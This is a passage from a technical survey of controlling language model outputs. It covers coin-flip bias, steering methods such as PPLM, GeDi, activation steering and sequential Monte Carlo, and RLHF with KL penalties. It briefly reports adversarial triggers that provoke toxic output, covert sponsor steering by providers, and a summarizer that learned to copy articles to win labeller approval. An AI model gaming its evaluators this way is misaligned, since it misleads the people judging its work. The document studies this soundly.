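Some of these failures show a lack of skill at the task itself. Qwen broke the rules of the grid in 57.1% of its attempts at a short path and 55.5% of its attempts at a safe one. If those figures include every invalid path, about 43% of its paths were valid in the first case and 45% in the second. Roughly two thirds of the valid paths in the first case were short enough, but only one in twelve of those in the second was safe enough. Perhaps the model tends to write fairly direct paths anyway, so asking for one changes little.

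Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas wanted their own method to beat the prompting baseline, so a more carefully written prompt might have done better. They also say that an instruction about style can work consistently in the strongest models but erratically in smaller ones, and that models may fail to follow such instructions in a long prompt. The grid results do not test either claim.

### Requests for a distribution

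Sometimes a user wants many outputs in certain proportions, such as a set of stories in which half end happily. The simplest case is asking a model to flip a fair coin. In 2023, Bhargava and colleagues listed control over a whole output distribution as an open problem.

If each flip is requested in a separate conversation, the model has no record of its earlier answers. The only randomness comes from the draw of the next token, so to simulate a fair coin the model has to give "heads" and "tails" equal probabilities. A base model that continues "I flipped a coin and it landed on" should produce heads as often as writers do after those words, which need not be half the time. A post-trained model can describe a fair coin correctly, but its next-token probabilities may not match the description. Nobody can detect a bias from a single answer, because both "heads" and "tails" are acceptable.

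*Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) reports that language models could state the right probabilities but gave heavily biased answers when they had to flip a coin or roll a die. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Van Koevering and Kleinberg, which found that models reproduce human biases about coin flips and often exaggerate them. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* makes the general claim in its title.

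In that paper, both base and post-trained models came much closer to a fair coin when the prompt asked for a list of 20 results at once. The total variation distance from the target was at most 0.05, which for a coin means between 45% and 55% heads. In a list, the earlier results are part of the prefix, so the model can balance later results against them. This gives the right proportions but not necessarily independent flips. A model that always wrote ten heads and ten tails would have a distance of zero, but 20 flips of a fair coin contain exactly ten heads only about 18% of the time.

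*Flipping Against All Odds* proposes to reduce the bias by having a program supply the random draws. The model receives one draw, along with descriptions of the target distribution and the distribution the program used, and decides whether to accept the draw. If the target is 30% heads and the program flips a fair coin, the model should accept every tail and three in seven heads. It still has to choose at random which heads to accept, so some of the original difficulty remains. For the stories, a program can avoid the problem entirely by flipping the coin itself and then asking for either a happy or a sad ending. This requires the user to name each alternative and its probability, which is easy for two endings but not for the full variety of human stories.

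## Steering a frozen model from outside

A prompt can influence a language model only through the text that the model continues. Steering intervenes during generation and leaves the model's parameters frozen. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) describes the problem that steering addresses, which is that large models imitate natural language well enough to write realistic text, but it is "difficult to control which regions of the distribution they generate".

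Most steering methods try to approximate p(x | a), using the frozen language model for p(x) and a separate attribute model for p(a | x). They differ mainly in where they act. Some change vectors inside the network, some change its next-token probabilities, and some generate several texts and choose among them.

### Plug and Play Language Models

*Plug and Play Language Models* describes a method, PPLM, that changes vectors stored inside the network. Attention sets its weights by comparing a vector from the current token, called the query, with a vector from each token so far, called the key. It uses these weights to average a third kind of vector, the value. Programs normally store the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. Earlier tokens affect later predictions only through these stored vectors, so changing the vectors can change the influence of the earlier text without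 changing its words.

The user supplies an attribute model, which can be very simple. For a topic, Dathathri and colleagues used a list of words. The science list, for example, includes "telescope", "hypothesis" and "experiment". If w₁ to wₖ are the listed words, the attribute model's score is

log p(a | x) = log Σ p(wᵢ | text so far),

which is the logarithm of the probability that the next token is on the list. For sentiment, they trained a classifier with a single layer on film reviews. Its input is the average of the vectors that GPT-2 computes for the text, and it has about 1,000 parameters per attribute.

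To write one token, PPLM goes through these steps:

1. Compute the next-token probabilities and the attribute model's score from the stored keys and values, H.
2. Compute the gradient g of the score, which is the direction in which a small change to H would raise the score fastest.
3. Add α · g / ‖g‖^γ to H, where α sets the strength and γ controls how far the step depends on the gradient's size. Repeat from step 1, three times in total for word lists and ten for the sentiment classifier.
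4. Compute new next-token probabilities from the changed H, blend them with the original ones, and draw a token.

Without a counterweight, the text would soon drift into nonsense that happened to score well. PPLM therefore also adjusts H to keep the KL divergence between the changed and the original next-token probabilities small, though this term has a weight of only 0.01. The blending in step 4 is a second safeguard. If p is the original probability of a token and p′ the changed one, the program samples in proportion to

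p′^b · p^(1 − b),

with b between 0.8 and 0.95. At b = 0.9, a token that steering has raised from 0.0001 to 0.10 gets a weight of 0.05, so the blend removes about half of the increase before rescaling.

Dathathri and colleagues modelled the method on an algorithm that follows gradients to sample from a product of two distributions. However, the four steps don't guarantee samples from p(x | a). The word list concerns only the next token, and even the sentiment classifier looks just one token ahead.

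### What PPLM achieved with GPT-2

The tests used the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 with top-k sampling at k = 10. For topics, the researchers combined seven word lists with 20 neutral openings such as "The issue focused" and collected 420 texts for each variant of the method. For sentiment, they collected 90 texts per variant from 15 openings. Human annotators compared texts in pairs and chose which had the requested attribute, or answered "both" or "neither". They also rated fluency from 1 to 5.

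They also tested reranking, in which the program generates ten texts, discards repetitive ones, and keeps those the attribute model scores highest. It kept three texts for topics and one for sentiment.

| Variant | On topic | Fluency | Requested sentiment | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Reranking only | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Steering only | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
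| Steering and reranking | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

Steering put 46.9% of texts on topic without choosing among them, which is more than reranking could have achieved even with a perfect judge. If 11.1% of unsteered texts are on topic, many batches of ten contain fewer than three such texts, so keeping the best three from each batch could raise the share to at most about 36%. The small gain from reranking shows that the word list was also far from a perfect judge.

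Steering affected positive and negative text very differently, which the sentiment average doesn't show. Steering alone raised the share of positive texts from 3.7% to 41.5%, but the share of negative ones only from 34.8% to 37.8%, while fluency fell sharply for both. The unsteered model already wrote enough negative text that reranking its samples raised the negative share to 54.8% with no loss of fluency. So steering had a large effect only on the kind of text that GPT-2 rarely wrote without it.

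The success rate also varied by topic. With steering and reranking together, 69.4% of the politics texts were on topic, but only 27.2% of the military texts were.

Steering could also overcome an opening that conflicted with the desired output. Steered toward positive sentiment, PPLM continued "The food is awful" with "but there is also the music, the story and the magic!" and went on to praise a rock musical. The researchers needed two or three times the usual steering strength for such combinations. The published examples do not show how often this works.

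### Comparison with CTRL and weighted decoding

CTRL, which learned its control codes during training, performed about as well as PPLM with reranking. On the five topics that matched a code, 50.0% of CTRL's texts were on topic, against 56.0% for PPLM. On sentiment, CTRL scored 76.7% and PPLM 70.0%, but with only 30 pairs of texts, that is a difference of two texts. A GPT-2 model that OpenAI had trained further to write positive text did much worse than PPLM. PPLM scored 84.4% in this comparison, and the paper lists the GPT-2 model's score as 13.3% in one table and 26.7% in another.

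The researchers also tried weighted decoding, which changes only the next-token probabilities. For topics, it multiplied the probability of each listed word by 11 and sampled from the five most probable tokens. With this method, 35.7% of texts were on topic, compared with 47.8% for PPLM with reranking. For sentiment, it multiplied each token's probability by the classifier's score, and 18.9% of texts had the intended sentiment, no better than unsteered GPT-2.

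Dathathri and colleagues conclude that changing the internal vectors works better than reweighting the output. One reason they give is that weighted decoding raises the probability of only the words on its list, while PPLM also raises that of related words. In one science text, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before any listed word. But they describe their version of weighted decoding as a weak baseline, and later methods that reweight the output did much better.

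The percentages also depend on what the annotators compared each text with. On the same openings and sentiments, PPLM with reranking scored 73.7% for sentiment when compared with other variants of PPLM, but 61.1% when compared with weighted decoding. Differences within one comparison are therefore more reliable than the absolute figures.

### Reducing toxic text with PPLM

A program can make toxic text less likely by moving against the gradient of a toxicity classifier. Dathathri and colleagues tested this with ten adversarial triggers, strings of odd tokens that an automatic search had found to provoke racist output from GPT-2. Steering reduced the toxic share of 500 texts from 63.6% to 4.6%.

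The results for ordinary prompts were mixed. With one-word prompts, the toxic share fell from 10% to 6% for "Asians" and from 12% to 4% for "Jews", but rose from 8% to 10% for "Blacks". Each figure comes from 50 texts, and none of the changes is statistically significant. The test therefore provides good evidence that steering counteracts an attack that makes most outputs toxic, but little evidence about its effect when toxic text is already fairly rare. The method works in both directions, so, as the researchers acknowledge, someone could also use it to produce more toxic text.

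### Adding a vector to the activations

PPLM computes new gradients for every token. Activation steering needs less computation because it finds a useful direction once and adds it to the model's activations, the vectors inside the network, whenever the model generates text. It builds on the same kind of evidence as the 2017 experiment in which fixing the value of one unit made a network write favourable or unfavourable reviews.

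In a 2023 paper on activation engineering, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues obtained such directions from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and tested them on GPT-2. If h⁺ and h⁻ are the activations that the two prompts produce at some layer, the program replaces the activation h of a new text with

h + c (h⁺ − h⁻),

where c is the strength. The difference cancels much of what the prompts share and keeps what distinguishes them. The program needs no gradients during generation, and the extra addition costs very little. A related method from the same year, inference-time intervention, changes the output of selected attention operations to make answers more truthful.

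A fixed vector has the same strength even when the text already has the attribute or when the attribute would be out of place, and it may carry other properties along with the intended one. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas tried to reduce these side effects by steering the queries. Queries determine which earlier positions attention draws on, but they do not directly overwrite the information carried from layer to layer.

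Their method first converts the query activations with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each activation as a combination of features, few of which are active at once. For every attribute k, it averages the descriptions of labelled examples to get a centre cₖ. It then takes the description z of the model's initial answer and follows the gradient of

log [ exp(−‖z − cₐ‖²) / Σₖ exp(−‖z − cₖ‖²) ],

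where a is the wanted attribute. This moves z closer to the wanted centre relative to the other centres. The program converts z back into query activations and generates the answer from them.

When Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas applied an intervention of fixed strength at layer 17, changing the main stream of activations disturbed later layers 10 to 100 times as much as changing the queries. On the grid task, steering the queries worked about as well and changed next-token probabilities much less. They report that their method did at least as well as prompting on grid paths, the style of feedback to students, and truthfulness.

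*Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) also compared steering with prompting, using four diffusion language models. A diffusion model fills in and revises all positions of a text over many steps instead of writing from left to right. In these tests, steering with sparse features gave the most consistent control, while steering the main stream of activations and prompting each failed on some models.

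Both comparisons come from researchers proposing a new steering method. The comparisons cover small or medium-sized open models, which tend to follow instructions less reliably, so they do not show that steering would beat a well-written request to a leading assistant. A better reason to use steering is that users can adjust how strong its effect is. Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, point out that users cannot specify precisely in a request how formal a text should be. They add that an instruction such as "do not mention cats" can make a model more likely to mention them.

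### Reweighting the next token

A program can also multiply each next-token probability by an estimate of how well the token fits the attribute, without changing the activations. But with an ordinary classifier, every token the program writes would require testing about 50,000 versions of the text, one for each possible next token.

Krause and colleagues found a way to score all the candidates at once. Their method, GeDi, uses a second, smaller language model trained with control codes in the manner of CTRL. One run of the small model with the code for positive text and one with the code for negative text give two probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. Bayes' rule turns each pair into the probability that the text is positive if that token comes next. The program then samples in proportion to

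p(v | prefix) · P(positive | prefix, v)^ω,

where ω sets the strength.

Suppose GPT-2 is continuing "The soup was", and the small model was trained on film reviews. For simplicity, assume that the two codes are equally likely so far and that only four next words are possible.

| Next word | GPT-2 | Small model, positive code | Small model, negative code | P(positive) | Result, ω = 1 | Result, ω = 4 |
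|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| served | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| bland | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.0002 |
| delicious | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| directed | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.004 |

For "delicious", P(positive) is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.04) = 0.90. At ω = 1, its weight is 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18. The four weights add up to 0.46, so its new probability is 0.18 / 0.46 = 0.39.

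The main advantage of comparing two codes is that it steers sentiment without bringing in the small model's subject matter. Given only the positive code, the small model would continue "The soup was" with "directed" 40% of the time, because film reviews often contain that word. Both codes favour "directed" equally, so comparing them leaves it at the low probability the large model gave it. In experiments by Krause and colleagues, a small model trained on film reviews tended to turn the openings of book chapters into film reviews when it wrote the text itself. When it only steered the largest GPT-2, the result read like a book and had the requested tone.

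In a human evaluation with 50 such openings, GeDi controlled sentiment slightly better than PPLM. So reweighting the output can work as well as changing the activations, at least for sentiment. Weighted decoding probably failed in the PPLM tests more because of the particular version used than because of reweighting itself.

FUDGE, a 2021 method by Yang and Klein, uses a classifier to predict from an unfinished text whether the finished text will have the attribute. The predicted probability is the term missing from the one-step form of Bayes' rule. If these predictions were exact, sampling with ω = 1 would draw texts from p(x | a). GeDi instead estimates how strongly the words so far suggest one code over the other. The two estimates can differ, for example when a text starts with complaints but is likely to end happily.

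DExperts, published the same year by Liu, Sap and colleagues, uses an "expert" model trained on wanted text and an "anti-expert" trained on unwanted text. It multiplies each word's probability by the expert's probability for that word divided by the anti-expert's. In the soup example, using the two codes as expert and anti-expert would multiply the probability of "delicious" by 9, which gives 0.77 after rescaling. GeDi at ω = 1 has a weaker effect because P(positive) cannot exceed 1, so no word can gain more than a factor of two over a neutral one.

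Dekoninck and colleagues combine these methods in a single framework. Given several next-token distributions Q₁ to Qₙ with weights λ₁ to λₙ, they look for the distribution P that minimises the weighted sum of the divergences KL(P ‖ Qᵢ). The solution is

P(v) ∝ ∏ Qᵢ(v)^(λᵢ / Λ), where Λ = λ₁ + … + λₙ.

Giving a distribution a negative weight pushes the output away from it. For example, if F is a model's distribution after a prompt that asks for formal language and M is its ordinary distribution, the combination 2F − M gives each token a probability proportional to F(v)² / M(v). In one example about pandas, the formal prompt alone produced "fascinating creatures", while the combination introduced the animal by its Latin name.

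A classifier can be added to the same formula, but it must score each candidate token separately. Dekoninck and colleagues therefore run it only on the most likely tokens and give all the others the score of the text so far. This reduces computation, but the classifier cannot promote a suitable word that is unlikely under the language model.

### Keeping several partial texts

With reweighting, the program commits to one token at a time and can't go back if a later token shows that the text has gone wrong. Sequential Monte Carlo, the method Power-SMC uses, avoids this by extending many partial texts, called particles, in parallel. Lew, Tan and colleagues (2023) proposed it for steering in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* and reported that it takes about as much computation as beam search.

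Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, use two kinds of check. Fast ones, such as whether the next token fits a grammar, block unsuitable tokens at every step. Slow ones, such as running an unfinished program to see whether it crashes, judge only the tokens that the program has already drawn. Each particle carries a weight, which changes at every step according to

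new weight = old weight · mₜ · φ(text with the new token) / φ(text before it).

Here mₜ is the total probability of the tokens that the fast checks allowed, and φ is the score from the slow checks.

The factor mₜ corrects the bias caused by blocking. In the earlier example of three binary digits with exactly one 1, all three texts should be equally likely, but blocking produced 100 twice as often as 001 or 010. Generating 100 involves two steps at which only half of the probability is allowed, so its weight is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The other two texts each involve one such step, so their weights are 1/2. Among 1,000 particles, there would be about 500 copies of 100 and 250 of each of the others. Multiplying these counts by the weights gives about 125 for each text.

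Sequential Monte Carlo resamples during generation, because applying the weights only at the end would waste computation on texts that had failed long before. When the weights become too uneven, it draws a new set of particles in proportion to them, which copies the promising texts and drops most of the others. Under mild conditions, the distribution of the weighted texts approaches the correct one as the number of particles grows.

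Loula and colleagues tested the method on data-science code, database queries, goal inference and molecular design. With it, small open models beat models more than eight times as large. Methods that applied the checks only to finished texts did worse, even with five to ten times as many particles. The researchers also estimated how far each method's output was from the correct distribution, and the best-performing methods were the closest. A method could also have done well by finding one good answer, so this result supports treating control as a sampling problem.

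All four tasks have checks a computer can run on unfinished work. Tone has no such check, so the program would need a classifier that gives useful scores early in the text. Without early information, as when a text is required to end in "love", no particle would gain or lose weight before the last word, and the method would be no better than generating complete texts and weighting them afterwards. Copying particles also reduces variety, a weakness that Power-SMC shares.

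### Strength and fluency

Restricting a model to a region does not by itself require much loss of fluency. For any distribution q that produces only texts with attribute a,

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p(x | a)) − ln p(a).

The first term on the right is zero only when q is exactly p(x | a), so the smallest possible divergence from the unsteered model is −ln p(a). For an attribute found in 11.1% of texts, this minimum is 2.2 nats per text, or 0.022 nats per token in a 100-token text. Much of the damage that readers notice must therefore come from approximation errors or from steering too strongly. After an opening such as "The food is awful", however, praise is rarer and the unavoidable divergence is larger.

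Dathathri and colleagues showed the effect of steering strength using the science word list and the opening "The potato". Their usual strength was α = 0.01. At 0.04, their sample was still grammatical but scientifically absurd, and at 0.05 and 0.1 it repeated "experiment" endlessly. Other samples collapsed at 0.03, so no single threshold is safe. Strongly steered texts repeated much less when the program steered only the first 20 tokens, presumably because the beginning had already set the topic.

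Wu and Sun (2022), in *Efficient and Training-Free Control of Language Generation*, measured a similar collapse with a simpler method called gamma sampling. It raises the total probability of a chosen group of tokens to a power and rescales the rest. To shorten sentences, they chose full stops, question marks and exclamation marks. At one strong setting the power was about 0.16, which would raise a total probability of 5% to 62% and one of 0.01% to 23%. The smallest GPT-2's sentences then averaged 13 words instead of 38, but its perplexity rose from 57 to 6,844 because punctuation appeared where no sentence could end.

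Applying nucleus sampling before steering, with a threshold of 0.8, reduced the perplexity to 16.5 and still gave sentences of 11 words. Truncation removes the full stop wherever it is very unlikely, so steering can promote it only where it fits. This protects fluency with little computation, but it also prevents steering from introducing tokens to which the model assigns low probability.

Zhou and colleagues found that steering diffusion models with constant strength raised perplexity and reduced variety, and that the damage grew when they steered several attributes together. In one of their models, a text's topic was half developed after the first 2% of the steps, while its sentiment took 23%. With constant strength, most of the steering toward a topic therefore happens after the topic has largely settled.

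Their analysis explains the waste. For small pushes, the effect grows in proportion to the strength, but the divergence from the unsteered model grows with the square of the strength. If only one step in ten affects the attribute and a push adds the same divergence at every step, pushing at that step alone has the same effect as pushing at all ten, with a tenth of the divergence. Zhou and colleagues' schedule follows this principle, and it improved the balance between control and quality in their tests. GPT-2 is autoregressive and has no comparable series of revisions, so the measured timings do not apply to it.

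### Texts that only satisfy the attribute model

A steering program optimizes for the attribute model's score, whether or not the text has the intended property. For example, Dathathri and colleagues' word list for outer space contains the word "space". When they used the list to steer GPT-2 from the opening "The pizza", it wrote about a restaurant with "space to accommodate two additional space spaces". The text scores well on the list but has nothing to do with outer space.

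Stronger steering makes such failures more common. Suppose 11% of texts really are about space and score 0.6, one text in a thousand is nonsense that scores 0.99, and all other texts score zero. Sampling in proportion to p(x) times the score gives 1.5% nonsense. If the program raises the score to the tenth power, nonsense makes up 58% of the output. Reranking has the same weakness when it selects the highest-scoring text from a very large number of candidates.

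For this reason, the attribute model that steered the text should not also judge it. Dathathri and colleagues used human annotators and a second sentiment classifier. The annotators found the requested sentiment in 19.3% of unsteered texts and 39.6% of steered ones, while the second classifier found it in 52.2% and 64.4%. The classifier probably counted many neutral texts as having the requested sentiment, whereas annotators could answer "neither".

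### Cost per token

Krause and colleagues measured how long the largest GPT-2 took to generate each token: 0.060 seconds without steering, 0.095 seconds with GeDi and 3.116 seconds with PPLM. At those speeds, a 256-token text would take about 15 seconds without steering, 24 seconds with GeDi and 13 minutes with PPLM. PPLM is slow because it runs calculations forwards and backwards through the network up to ten times for each token.

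Because PPLM is so slow, plain rejection sampling can be the better choice for attributes that are not very rare. For the topics in the PPLM tests, a match takes nine unsteered texts on average. PPLM takes about 52 times as long per text and succeeds 46.9% of the time, so each success takes as long as generating about 111 unsteered texts. The topic experiments used three updates per token instead of ten, but even if that cut the time to three tenths, each success would still take as long as about 33 unsteered texts. Rejection sampling does, however, require a reliable way to recognise the topic, and the word lists did this poorly. Steering becomes more worthwhile as the attribute gets rarer.

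Newer methods have reduced the overhead. Wu and Sun report that gamma sampling is at least 100 times as fast as PPLM. Dekoninck and colleagues cut the number of model calls by up to 64% without changing the final distribution. In their method, models that need less compute propose several tokens, and models that need more compute then check them.

### Steering by the provider

Users who set the steering strength themselves know that the output is steered, but a company that runs a model for others could steer it without telling them. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) uses the term "probability placement" for one version of this, in which an assistant becomes more likely to recommend a sponsor's product in what looks like its ordinary advice. Because the assistant can still recommend other products, users can't detect the change from any single answer.

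Camargo proves that outputs alone cannot identify the cause of such a preference. Let p(v) be the model's probability for the next token and Q(v) the probability the company wants. Before softmax, the company adds

s(v) = ln (Q(v) / p(v))

to the token's score. Softmax then gives a probability proportional to p(v) · Q(v) / p(v) = Q(v), exactly as intended. The only condition is that p(v) must be above zero wherever Q(v) is, and softmax already ensures that. A different model trained to produce Q without any steering would give the same answers, so an outsider who sees only those answers cannot tell the two systems apart.

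An auditor can still detect the preference, for instance by asking for the same comparison many times with the brands in a different order. To find its source, the auditor needs more access, such as a reference copy of the model or a cryptographically signed record of the software and settings that produced each answer. Even a signed record would show only that the company ran the system it declared, and someone would still have to judge whether the settings were fair. Camargo's argument is theoretical, and he states that it provides no evidence that major providers steer their models this way.

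## Moving the distribution by further training

A steering program has to run every time the model generates text. A developer can instead change the model's weights once, so that ordinary sampling produces the kind of text they want.

### Fine-tuning on chosen text

The simplest way to move the distribution is fine-tuning, which continues next-token training on documents that have the desired attribute. The loss is the same as in pretraining, but the documents come from a different distribution, so the model's output shifts toward it. Because the model starts with what it learned in pretraining, it needs far fewer documents than a new model would.

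The model can write its own fine-tuning documents. Suppose a developer generates a million texts, keeps the 11% that are on the wanted topic, and fine-tunes the model on those. This is rejection sampling, so the kept texts follow p(x | a), the model's original distribution restricted to texts on topic a, which is also the distribution with the lowest expected loss on such texts. The developer generates the rejected texts only once, to build the training set, whereas a user who samples the original model until a text on the topic appears has to go through rejected texts for each new request. The fine-tuned model only approximates p(x | a), because the sample is finite and because, as Lin and colleagues proved, there are conditional distributions that no efficient autoregressive model can match.

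Fine-tuning on documents written by people, like using CTRL's control codes, also brings in whatever else the documents have in common. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) describes a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies. The model wrote biographies, as intended, but only 7.4% were about women, presumably because Wikipedia has far more biographies of men.

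### Training on human preferences

For many attributes no suitable collection of texts exists, but people can recognise a good example. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used such judgements to train the 774-million-parameter GPT-2. They first fine-tuned it on books, then had it write 24-token continuations of passages from books. Paid labellers picked the most "positive and happy" of four continuations of each passage or, in a separate task, the most vividly descriptive.

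From these choices the researchers trained a reward model, a copy of the language model that outputs a single number r(x) for a text. They fitted it so that

P(labeller picks text i) = exp(r(xᵢ)) / Σ exp(r(xⱼ)),

where the sum runs over the four continuations. This is the softmax function again, applied to rewards.

Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model over two million continuations. The model wrote a continuation, the reward model scored it, and the update made high-scoring texts more probable. If p is the distribution before this training and q the distribution of the model in training, the score was

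r(x) − b ln (q(x) / p(x)).

The second term penalizes moving away from the original model. Its average over the model's own texts is b times the KL divergence of q from p, so each nat of divergence adds b to the average penalty. When the researchers removed the penalty, the model continued different passages with the same gibberish, which began "These These These sound flowed instantly".

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that without a KL penalty, the average reward is highest when the model writes only the single best-scoring text, even if the reward measures exactly what people want.

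With the penalty, the method worked well for style. After training on 5,000 comparisons, labellers preferred the trained model's passages to the original's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for descriptiveness. Using four times as many comparisons did not clearly improve the results. Labellers also preferred the trained model's passages 77% of the time to those of a model trained on the score of a sentiment classifier for Amazon reviews. Steering methods often use classifiers of that kind.

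These percentages depend on the judgments of labellers from the same company that supplied the training choices. Two labellers agreed on which continuation was happiest only 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, while two of the researchers agreed 62% of the time.

The results for summaries show that a model can learn the wrong behaviour when labellers reward it. After 60,000 comparisons, the model copied 98% of the sentences in its news summaries straight from the article. Labellers preferred its summaries to those written by people for 84% of the articles, and preferred the first three sentences of the article even more. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. Copying did improve accuracy, with 29 of 30 such summaries accurate, compared with 6 of 30 from the original model.

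### The optimum of the penalised objective

A short calculation gives the distribution that this training aims for. The average score is

J(q) = Σ q(x) r(x) − b · KL(q ‖ p).

Define a target distribution by

p_r(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/b) / Z, where Z = Σ p(x) exp(r(x)/b).

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(x) = b [ln p_r(x) − ln p(x) + ln Z]. When this goes into J(q), the terms with ln p(x) cancel, leaving

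J(q) = b ln Z − b · KL(q ‖ p_r).

The first part does not depend on q, and the divergence is zero only when q = p_r. The best possible model therefore samples from p_r. Korbak and colleagues give this result, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a similar short proof.

Suppose a model can write only three texts.

| Text | Original probability | Reward | Optimum, b = 1 | Optimum, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
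| A | 0.7 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.71 |

At b = 1, the weights are 0.7, 0.2e = 0.54 and 0.1e² = 0.74. Dividing each by their sum, 1.98, gives the probabilities in the table. Halving b squares the exponential factors, so C gains much more. The average reward rises from 0.4 in the original model to 1.02 at b = 1 and 1.62 at b = 0.5, while the divergence from the original rises to 0.34 and then 1.21 nats. As b approaches zero, the probability of C approaches 1.

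The optimum has the same form as Bayes' rule for attributes, p(x | a) = p(x) p(a | x) / p(a). If the reward is b ln p(a | x), then exp(r(x)/b) equals p(a | x), Z equals p(a), and the optimum is exactly p(x | a). For a strict rule, such as a ban on curse words, the factor is 1 for texts without a curse and 0 for the rest, so the permitted texts keep their relative probabilities. If the reward is instead ln p(a | x), the factor is p(a | x) to the power 1/b, and a small b acts like a high steering strength.

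Korbak and colleagues therefore treat this kind of training and steering as two ways of approximating the same target distribution. Training adjusts the model's weights to bring its distribution close to the target, while rejection sampling and PPLM keep the original weights and try to draw texts from the target. Either can fail because the reward or attribute model describes the wrong target, or because the method does not get close enough to the right one.

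The divergence in this calculation, KL(q ‖ p_r), weights texts by how often the trained model writes them. Unlike in pretraining, the developer can minimise a divergence in this direction, because the program can compute p_r for any text up to the constant Z. But this direction only lightly penalises a model that leaves out whole kinds of text, such as the invented model that wrote only news reports. So if training falls short of the optimum, a likely error is that the model's output lacks variety.

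In practice, training falls short of the best achievable result. Ziegler and colleagues estimated that result for a known reward by generating many continuations and reweighting them. After training on two million continuations, their model was still well below it, though longer training closed most of the gap. The KL penalty may also matter less than the theory suggests. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training once the model reaches a certain divergence.

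### Requiring a property in a set share of texts

A reward applies to one text at a time, so it cannot express a requirement such as "half of the biographies should be about women". No single biography satisfies or breaks that rule. Khalifa and colleagues developed a method for such requirements. Among all distributions in which the chosen properties have the required averages, they look for the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original model. In the usual case it has the form

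p(x) exp(λ₁f₁(x) + … + λₖfₖ(x)) / Z,

where fᵢ(x) is 1 if the text has property i and 0 otherwise, and the numbers λᵢ are adjusted until the shares are right. This is the penalised optimum again, but with weights that follow from the required shares.

In the original model, a biography is about a woman with probability 0.074 and about someone else with probability 0.926. To make the odds even, the exponential factor for biographies of women has to be 0.926 / 0.074, or 12.5, so λ is 2.53. Each biography of a woman becomes 6.8 times as probable as before, and every other biography becomes 0.54 times as probable. The relative odds within each group stay the same, and the divergence from the original model is 0.65 nats per biography.

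Training a model to sample from this target is harder than computing it. The program samples texts from a recent version of the model, weights each by its target probability divided by its probability under that version, and trains on the weighted texts. This lowers KL(target ‖ model), the direction of KL divergence that heavily penalises a model for missing a kind of text the target includes.

After training, about 36% of the biographies were about women, against a target of 50%. In another test, the researchers set targets for four professions at once. The share of biographies about science rose from 1.5% to about 20% (the target was 40%), and the share about sports fell from 19.5% to 11.9% (the target was 10%). When they asked for only scientists, half of them women, they got 74.7% scientists and 28.8% women. Each time the model moved a long way toward the targets, but a user who needed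 an exact balance would still have to correct the output.

Khalifa and colleagues also compared their method with Ziegler and colleagues' method on 17 ordinary requirements, such as containing a certain word or having a positive tone. Ziegler's method met the requirements slightly more often but produced less varied text. In one set of 10,000 samples that were supposed to be very positive, one sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism appeared 4,418 times, and another sentence appeared 3,560 times. Every text that met the requirement received the same reward, so the optimal model would have kept the original odds between those texts. The repetition therefore shows that training did not reach the optimum, and the lenient direction of the divergence makes this kind of failure likely.

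### Less variety after post-training

Today's assistants have gone through several kinds of further training, and many studies have found that their output varies less than that of base models or people. In 2023, Guo and colleagues found that ChatGPT's text had lower perplexity than human text, which fits a shift toward probable text. But perplexity does not measure variety, since a model could write the same surprising sentence every time.

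*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the Llama 3.1 base models, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with four post-trained versions of each. The first test asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers per model. The base models' answers were spread fairly evenly. The post-trained models strongly favoured 7, and by a standard measure, most of them gave answers at least about ten times as far from an even distribution as the base models' answers. The base models also chose 7 most often, so post-training seems to have exaggerated an existing preference.

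When the models wrote ten numbers in a row, the frequencies became more even, and three of the post-trained 70-billion-parameter versions were then closer to even than the base model. But they did this by avoiding repeats. Ten random draws from eleven numbers contain about three repeats on average, and the base models' lists usually did too. The post-trained models' lists most often had none, which would happen in only about one in 650 lists of random draws.

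Predictability is a disadvantage in games. West and Potts had the models play rock-paper-scissors against a program that had access to their probabilities and countered the most likely move. The 70-billion-parameter base model lost 49.4% of rounds and won 34.4%. Meta's post-trained version lost 67.1% and won 17.0%.

They also held small poetry contests on four topics, with five poems from each of three models. In every contest, human judges chose a poem by the base model as the most original. They never chose one as the most pleasant, and preferred one overall in only one contest. The base model's poem about coffee began with "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine", while a post-trained model's poem began with "Rich aroma fills the air". Four topics are too few for a general conclusion about poetry, but the result suggests one way that training on preferences could reduce originality, since the judges'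 preferences followed pleasantness more than originality.

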